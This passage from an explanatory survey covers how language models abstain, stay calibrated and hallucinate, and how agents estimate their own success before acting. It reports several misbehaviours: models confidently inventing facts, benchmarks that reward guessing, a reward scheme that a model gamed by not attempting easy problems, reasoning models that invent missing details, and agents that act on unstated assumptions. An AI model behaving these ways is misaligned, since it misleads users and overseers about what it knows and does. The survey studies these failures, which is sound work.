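counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at most τ. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, τ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%.

The proof needs only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, so it falls in one of the first 90 at least 90% of the time, however bad the predictor is.

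A developer could have the predictor abstain unless the set contains a single label, but the 90% does not apply to the single-label answers alone. Suppose a test for a disease has two possible results, and 800 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both, which is always correct. The other 200 patients get a single label, and the guarantee still holds if 100 of those labels are wrong.

At a new hospital the cases are generally no longer exchangeable, so the 90% guarantee can fail. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed a correction for covariate shift that weights each calibration example by how common its kind of input is in the new setting relative to the old one. If portable X-rays make up 10% of images at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, each portable image gets a weight of 5 and each other image a weight of 0.56. The guarantee holds again if the weights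 are right. For an image of a kind that the old hospital never produced, the weight is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. This is the right response, but somebody has to know that the old hospital never produced such images.

In 2023, Barber and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shift be known. Their method uses weights fixed in advance, such as higher weights for recent examples, and they proved a limit on how far coverage can fall below the target. The limit is a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the data's distribution would change if the new case swapped places with an old one. If the new case is entirely unlike the old ones, the limit can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

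### Conformal abstention for language models

Open-ended answers do not fit easily into prediction sets, because a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore apply the conformal threshold to an uncertainty score for the model's one answer. The threshold fixes how often the model answers. Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound on how often those answers are right:

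(1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n.

Here 1 − α is the share of questions the model should answer, 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of its correct answers that the threshold keeps, and c is the number of correct answers among the n calibration questions. For example, if a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, answers half of all questions, and the threshold keeps 75% of its correct answers, the bound is about 90%.

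The derivation treats c/n as the model's exact accuracy, but it is only an estimate from a sample. With 60 correct answers to 100 calibration questions, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the formula is not a strict guarantee for small samples.

Xu and colleagues base their score partly on how strongly the layers thought to store a model's factual knowledge change its internal activity. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 across six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a standard score based on word probabilities. With abstention, an average of 25% of the answers given were still wrong, though this was a lower share than with the competing methods. The calibration and test questions came from the same dataset each time, so the experiments did not test the method under distribution shift.

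*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method that directly controls the error rate among the answers a model gives. A developer chooses a maximum error rate and lists candidate thresholds for accepting an answer in advance. For each threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It selects the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below the maximum. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the requested error rate is unattainable.

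The high-stakes example needs this kind of guarantee, which takes the same amount of evidence. For a maximum error rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, a single candidate threshold needs 2,995 calibration answers without an error. With 100 candidates, each bound must hold with greater confidence, which raises the requirement to about 7,600. The paper also offers a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it would need about 1.5 million answers even for a single threshold. The paper's proof does not cover its printed algorithm, which tries every observed score as a threshold without tightening the confidence level.

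### What a novel situation breaks

The table lists what each guarantee assumes and how a truly novel situation can violate it.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What novelty can break |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The probabilities are on the correct side of the threshold | No past cases exist to check them |
| KWIK | The true rule is a candidate, and somebody supplies the answer after each abstention | The true rule may be one that nobody considered |
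| Goldwasser and colleagues; Kalai and Kanade | A batch of new inputs is available, and one candidate rule fits old and new labels | The first case arrives without a batch, or the correct labels have changed |
| Klivans and colleagues | A batch is available, and one rule does well on old and new data | The same two assumptions |
| Conformal prediction, including both methods for language models | The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases | The new case comes from a different source |
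| Weighted conformal prediction | The shift is known, or small | Nobody knows the right weights, or the shift is too large |

The consequences of a broken assumption also differ. A linear KWIK learner abstains on a road with an unfamiliar combination of the three listed features, but it may confidently give the wrong cost if the cost also depends on an unlisted feature, such as a toll. A language model with a calibrated threshold still answers new kinds of question when its uncertainty score is low enough, but the guaranteed error rate no longer applies to those answers.

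## Why do language models answer when they do not know?

A language model that does not know an answer often gives a plausible but false one, called a *hallucination*, instead of writing "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Semantic entropy would have flagged these answers because they differ, so the model's probabilities contained a sign that it was guessing.

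A language model that lacks a fact may answer wrongly either because it has no internal sign that the fact is missing or because it has one that does not change what it writes.

### Internal signals for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs inside Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

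Some features were active almost only on familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only on unfamiliar ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan" or a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The best of these features worked for all four subjects.

The researchers then strengthened or removed these features in the chat version of the smallest model. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the familiar-name feature made the model invent facts about a fictional player, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in larger models. The added signal was about twice as large as the model's existing activity, so the experiment shows that these features can control refusals,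 but not how much they affect them in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma 2, which has had no chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals rather than creating a new one.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar mechanism, a "can't answer" circuit of connected features that makes the model decline by default. A familiar name switches the circuit off, sometimes wrongly. For example, a model may have read a scientist's name many times but never her birthday. Recognising the name is then a poor guide to whether it can answer the question, just as a classifier can mislabel a familiar-looking image.

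### When the signal does not prevent an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model writes its first word. They computed a margin,

Δ = (highest logit of a word that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a word that begins an abstention).

If "The" has a logit of 12 and "Unsure" has 10, the margin is 2 and the model starts to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do.

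The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activity contained information about whether a question could be answered. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models also wrongly declined about 32% of the answerable ones, so their errors did not simply reflect a bias towards answering.

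To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. A gate of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged and a gate of 0 silences it. They first tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close counted as promoting an answer, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open counted as promoting abstention. Together they formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

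The answer-promoting components tended to lie in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a commitment to answer, and that later abstention signals are often too weak to reverse it. The way they selected components weakens this conclusion. They derive that tuning closes a gate when its component favours answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The "abstention" components do lower the margin overall, since removing them made models answer more often. But the method picked them because they separate the two kinds of question badly, so it is not surprising that they correct mistakes badly. Removing the "answer" components also made models answer more often, the opposite of what their name implies.

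The practical result is stronger. A small additional network that took the circuit's activity as input chose correctly between answering and declining in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. It wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions. On two datasets it was not trained on, the gain shrank to an average of 6.9 points. All these tests concern unanswerable questions and do not cover questions that have an answer the model gets wrong, such as the birthday question.

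### Why pretraining makes some errors unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues trace many hallucinations to pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues' newer proof also covers questions and "I don't know" responses, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors.

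The proof compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are random errors. To use the language model as a judge, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × (share misjudged in the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

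Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the text.

Language models answer when they do not know because every mistake in judging whether a statement is valid contributes to errors in generation. If the model judges an error to be valid, it gives the error enough probability to generate it sometimes. If it judges a valid statement to be an error, it gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold for being judged valid, and most of those are errors.

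Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong and misclassifies half the test. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore 2 × 50% − 2/364, or 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

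This model's probabilities are well calibrated, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct given the model's information. The model produces a false statement only when it picks one date at random and writes it as a fact. A model can therefore be well calibrated in this sense and still hallucinate constantly.

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on what fraction of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts correction terms that matter more for smaller collections, so the guaranteed rate is about 19% with a billion training examples of this kind and about 8% with a million. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those facts appear many times.

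The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text badly. Language models can abstain when uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. The remaining question is why later training does not reliably teach them to do so.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

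In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame the tests that developers use to choose between models. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error scores −L, the expected score of a guess is 0.2 − 0.8L.

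| Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

When only accuracy is scored, a model that guesses on 100 such questions scores about 20 points higher than one that abstains. With the penalty, the model that abstains scores higher, for the same reason that Chow's rule sets a higher confidence threshold for answering when errors are penalized more heavily.

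Kalai and colleagues had four leading models from 2025 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14% but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

They propose writing the scoring rule into each question so that a model can adjust to it. With the rule stated, the same fix improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. But stating a penalty of 3 or 9 did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at those penalties and would have done better by never answering.

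The experiment changed only the instructions and did not retrain any model. It supports the claim that accuracy scores reward guessing, but does not measure how much of today's hallucination those scores caused.

### What later training does to calibration

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when probabilities match how often things occur. If a model gave some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the loss. *Reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, rewards a model for good responses and removes this pressure.

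OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D on multiple-choice questions matched how often each was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. The choice of test matters because, on multiple-choice questions, the model's probability of writing a letter is also its confidence in that answer.

Newer experiments isolate the effect of the reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each, to answer questions and state their confidence. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the models generally became more overconfident than under any of the seven sound alternative rewards. One model was an exception on advanced mathematics, where many of its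 responses had an invalid format.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 whether the model states a confidence of 20% or 99%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues put the case for training in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. With a stated confidence c, it is

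1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore earns more reward both by stating its confidence accurately and by improving its answers. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, one of the small models trained with this reward became well calibrated on mathematics questions, and its accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

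Doubling the weight on the Brier score in this formula can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a real attempt. The best expected reward for an attempt becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of success, and this is negative when p is below 50%. A question with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Tan and colleagues trained a model this way on questions about short texts, some with relevant passages missing. Its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under correctness-only training.

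Besides giving up on unlikely answers, which might look like sensible abstention, the model sometimes gave up on easy questions. On one mathematics dataset, it learned to stay calibrated by not attempting the problems, and its accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy questions, of which it otherwise got 53% right.

Tan and colleagues' main experiments test each model on the kind of question it was trained on. They therefore show that a reward can teach a model accurate confidence within a subject, but not that the skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

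### Asking for caution in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention without training. Their prompt contains a request for the model's confidence, five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, and a scoring rule: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

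The researchers measured whether the prompt made a model decline only the questions it would have got wrong. Each time the model declined, they made it give its best guess. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% with a plain prompt to 36%.

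For this model, ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number worked slightly better, with 32% wrong. The prompt had a clearer advantage with an older model, Llama 3 8B. It also targeted abstentions better than two simpler versions of the prompt in 14 of 15 model-dataset combinations. This is some evidence that the method works on other questions, but all three datasets contain only short factual questions.

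Zong and colleagues also raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, in a version of the prompt without the principles. With the larger penalty, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when confidence is above 99.4%, so GPT-5 mini should have declined nearly every question it was not sure of. But the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% with the small penalty to 42.5% with the large one.

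## Do more capable language models judge their own knowledge better?

A language model that knows more facts makes fewer factual errors, even if it is no better at identifying which facts it lacks. It can also make fewer errors by abstaining more often, which a developer can cause by changing the prompt or reward. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model judges its own knowledge better. Stronger evidence would be better discrimination, meaning that the model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

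### Self-evaluation and model size in 2022

The best-known early evidence that larger models judge their own knowledge better comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022). The researchers tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They had each model answer open questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was "True" or "False". They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence.

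Larger models did better at this on almost every task. Accuracy on answers given more than 50% confidence was well above the model's usual level, and the improvement grew with model size. But the result depended on the format. Without worked examples in the prompt, confidence in a typical answer stayed close to 50%. On multiple-choice questions, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

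The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and taught the model to predict the share that were right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of task.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
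|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The models' skill at judging their own knowledge transferred well from trivia to arithmetic but poorly to story completion. Larger models generally transferred it better, but their calibration on new tasks was often poor. On word problems, which were new to both versions of the model, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident, so a user could not have known in advance whether to adjust the model's confidence up or down.

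### How AA-Omniscience scores knowledge and errors

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Each question has one short answer, such as the heating value of a type of coke. The models cannot search the web. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

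Another language model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). The test reports three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

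In the 2025 results, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would score by abstaining on every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability, measured by the company's index of ten other tests, did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

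In October 2026, the company released a new version with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed questions that were too easy for current models, which lowered most models' scores. Earlier figures, including those in press reports, therefore cannot be compared with the new ones. The table shows results for three models from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. The approximate values and limits are calculated from the published figures.

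| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% (highest) | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 (highest) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 4% (lowest) | 46 or less |

The most accurate model therefore gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A hypothetical example with 1,000 questions shows how the measures can diverge.

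| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 680 | 200 | 120 | 62.5% | 48 |
| Model B | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 45 |

Model A has the higher net score only because a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one. If an error should subtract more than 1.2 points, model B is the better choice. If each error subtracts ten points, B scores zero and A scores −1,320.

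### Better judgement or more abstention?

A model can have a low hallucination rate without judging its own knowledge well. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstains. If it instead tosses a coin before each question and abstains on tails, it gets about 30 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 50. The rate falls to 29% (20 of 70), even though the coin tosses are unrelated to which questions the model can answer correctly.

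The net score gives some protection against random abstention, since it falls from 20 to 10 in this example. But it fails for a model that is wrong more often than right. A model with 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones scores −40, and abstaining by the same coin flip raises its score to −20. Most of the models in the 2025 results had negative scores, so they could have raised their scores by abstaining at random.

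However, random abstention cannot explain Gemini 4 Carbon's results. Excluding partly correct answers, it answered about 63% of the questions and got about 93% of those right. If it had abstained at random, it would probably also have got about 93% of the declined questions right, yet no model in the test has an accuracy above 68%. Carbon must therefore have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, which requires an ability to distinguish them from questions it would have got right.

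It is harder to say whether discrimination has improved. The highest net score rose from 4.8 in 2025 to 54 on a harder set of questions, but the highest accuracy also rose, from 39% to 68%, so some of the gain came from knowing more. A test that records each model's results at a single confidence threshold can't show whether discrimination improved too. A fairer test would make each model answer every question and state its confidence, then compare the models' error rates when each keeps the same number of its most confident answers. If 50 of model A's 550 most confident answers are wrong, a stricter threshold would give A the same results as B, and B's only advantage is that it abstains more readily.

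### Larger models and models trained to reason

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models on longer responses about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation had three questions, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated checker looked up the sources and judged whether they supported the claims. For programming, it checked for invented packages and functions instead.

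Larger models in the same family made fewer unsupported claims. The average rate was 85% for GPT-5 nano, 76% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for GPT-5. For Claude 4.5, it was 80% for Haiku, 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. The rate depends on knowledge as well as judgement, because a model that knows the literature better also makes fewer false claims about it. Web search, which supplies information a model lacks, halved Opus's rate to 30%.

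In a smaller experiment that tested abstention more directly, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented items and guessed on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the needed fact.

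*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets that contain questions without a definite answer. For example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on such questions about equally often, so the study found no benefit from size.

These results are compatible with those from *HalluHard* because the two tests reward different abilities. A larger model may know more legal cases and so make fewer false claims about them. But a model can't work out this particular dog's weight from medical knowledge, so it has to notice that the information is missing.

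Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention on unanswerable ones further. The models sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones but do not abstain accordingly.

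The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning does not always have this effect. On the short questions used by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers train models to reason.

### Restraint and calibration measured separately

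In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) scored how readily models abstain separately from how well calibrated they are. Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. They tested 14 models with reasoning switched off.

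One score, restraint, is the share of responses in which a model abstains or hedges. Another measures calibration on the remaining answers. The combined score, which also rises when a model avoids unqualified false statements, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, scored 0.78, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.41, so newer models do not always score higher than older ones from another company.

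Four newer models could be compared with predecessors from the same family, and all four had higher combined scores. The table shows restraint and calibration error in percentage points.

| Older and newer model | Restraint | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 5 Sonnet | 82.2%, 73.7% | 40, 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 85.9%, 86.1% | 52, 42 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.5%, 28.0% | 70, 37 |
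| Llama 3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 36.5%, 42.5% | 46, 39 |

In these pairs, restraint hardly changed on average, and better calibration accounts for about nine tenths of the average gain in the combined score. The better calibration may not reflect better discrimination, though, because the researchers chose most of the questions to be beyond the models' knowledge, so lowering confidence on every answer would also have improved calibration.

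Four pairs are also too few for a firm conclusion. Even if newer models were no better on average, all four differences would point in the same direction one time in eight. The program that sorted the responses was also unreliable. A human check of 560 responses found that it had understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and by less for Claude models than for others.

Across the 14 models, Şenol and colleagues found no reliable link between restraint and calibration. The correlation was 0.33, but with so few models it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.67. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the most restraint but had only middling calibration, while GPT-5.4 mini ranked second-lowest on restraint and second-best on calibration. Users of GPT-5.4 mini get many more false answers than users of Haiku, but they have a somewhat better signal of which answers to check.

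The documents provided the clearest test of whether the models could tell when they had the answer. The researchers put the missing answer back into 259 of them and asked the same questions again. In 95.8% of the pairs, the models declined to answer when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. Models that were simply cautious about every question could not have done this. The other three groups of questions had no such control, so the models' restraint on invented people or recent events might reflect general caution.

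### How the wording of a request changes caution

In AA-Omniscience, models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. People asking for advice rarely say this, and they often word their requests in ways that encourage an answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested how much this matters with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

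He wrote six scenarios in which the data do not show that one thing caused another. In one, a company's employees wrote reports 40% faster after it adopted AI, but it had changed its working methods at the same time. One version of the prompt asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, and the other asked for advice a manager could present at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific reason to doubt the causal claim, such as another change that might explain the result.

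With the academic prompt, between 92% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious. With the request for advice, this fell to between 7% and 18%. Nearly all of those cautious responses came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or an argument for a plan, only one of 200 responses was cautious. After a follow-up request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious.

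The academic prompt and the follow-up both mention causal relationships, which partly reveals what the model should look for. A fairer test would compare requests that differ only in whether the user wants advice. All six scenarios also concern companies adopting AI. Still, the experiment shows that a model may be able to identify a weakness in the evidence and not mention it to someone about to act on that evidence. So a model's score on a test that invites abstention may overstate its caution in ordinary use.

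### Obscure facts and novel situations

Most of these tests use already published facts. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience set first became answerable in 2025. A model that declines a question about a published fact may have detected that the fact is rare in its training data, which is different from detecting that a situation is new.

Şenol and colleagues came closer to testing novelty by asking models about events that happened after their training. Across the 14 models, scores on these questions correlated at 0.95 with scores on questions about invented people and things. This suggests that a model cautious about one kind of unknown is also cautious about the other, but a general readiness to abstain would produce the same correlation. Neither score was clearly related to how well a model detected that a document lacked the answer, although 14 models are too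 few to rule out a link.

In *AbstentionBench*, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but they almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Success on one kind of unanswerable question therefore does not reliably predict success on another.

Tests set in artificial worlds avoid the problem of published facts, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes questions about a synthetic grid. On its hardest cases, the average hallucination rate was 15.5% for OpenAI's o3, 17.1% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the last two with reasoning switched on. This is only weak evidence that progress has stalled, since the researchers selected these cases because many models failed on them.

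Unfamiliar names may also make these tests easier than many novel situations. An invented artwork, for example, has a name the model has never seen. But a doctor might ask about giving two common drugs together to a patient with a common disease, when nobody has studied that combination. Each name is familiar, so a signal that responds to unfamiliar names would give no warning. The model would have to detect that the combination is new, and a high score on obscure facts is little evidence that it can.

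## Can AI agents tell which tasks are beyond them before they act?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or making payments. An agent that starts a task it cannot complete may have changed or deleted something by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot that answers a question it should have declined produces a false statement that the user can still check. A useful warning therefore has to come from the agent's *in-advance confidence*, the probability of success it estimates before trying a task.

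### Why a wrong assumption costs an agent more

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, give the example of a manager who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. Suppose the company employs two Sarahs and the agent picks the wrong one. A chatbot that made the same mistake might draft a letter, and the manager could correct the surname. The agent pays the money, then updates the tax records and emails the wrong employee as if its guess were a fact. The log shows the payment but not that the agent was guessing, so the manager never had a chance to object.

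Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

AI agents sometimes invent details that a user has left out. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Ruan and colleagues, who observed this in 2024 when they tested agents in ToolEmu, a simulated environment where users meant no harm but gave incomplete instructions. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

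Many tests of agents do not discourage proceeding without checking. In the database tasks of AgentBench, the grader compares the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. In WebArena, an agent that spends extra steps on checking may run out of steps and score nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting incentive to proceed *compliance bias*. It resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests of factual knowledge. The incentive to proceed is not uniform, though, since an agent that returns nothing scores 38% on another test, τ-bench, which is more than GPT-4o scores.

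### Forecasting success at coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments measuring how confident models were, before attempting a task, that they would succeed. They tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and o1, and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model read a task and gave the percentage chance that it would solve the task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would have severe consequences. In a separate run, the model wrote the code, and automatic tests checked it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving a probability.

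Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, although most distinguished the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Among the GPT and Llama models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC, which measures this ability to distinguish tasks, improved with general ability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. But most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models, so the Claude models may partly have been catching up.

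The study has no human baseline for these tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who found that language models were about as good as people, or better, at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones on questions about trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models may therefore be no worse at predicting their own success than the people who would otherwise do these tasks.

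### A game in which failure costs money

In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each contract, it gave a probability of success and then accepted or declined the offer. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed the tests and cost $1 if it failed, and the model received the result before the next offer. All earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, along with an instruction to learn from past failures.

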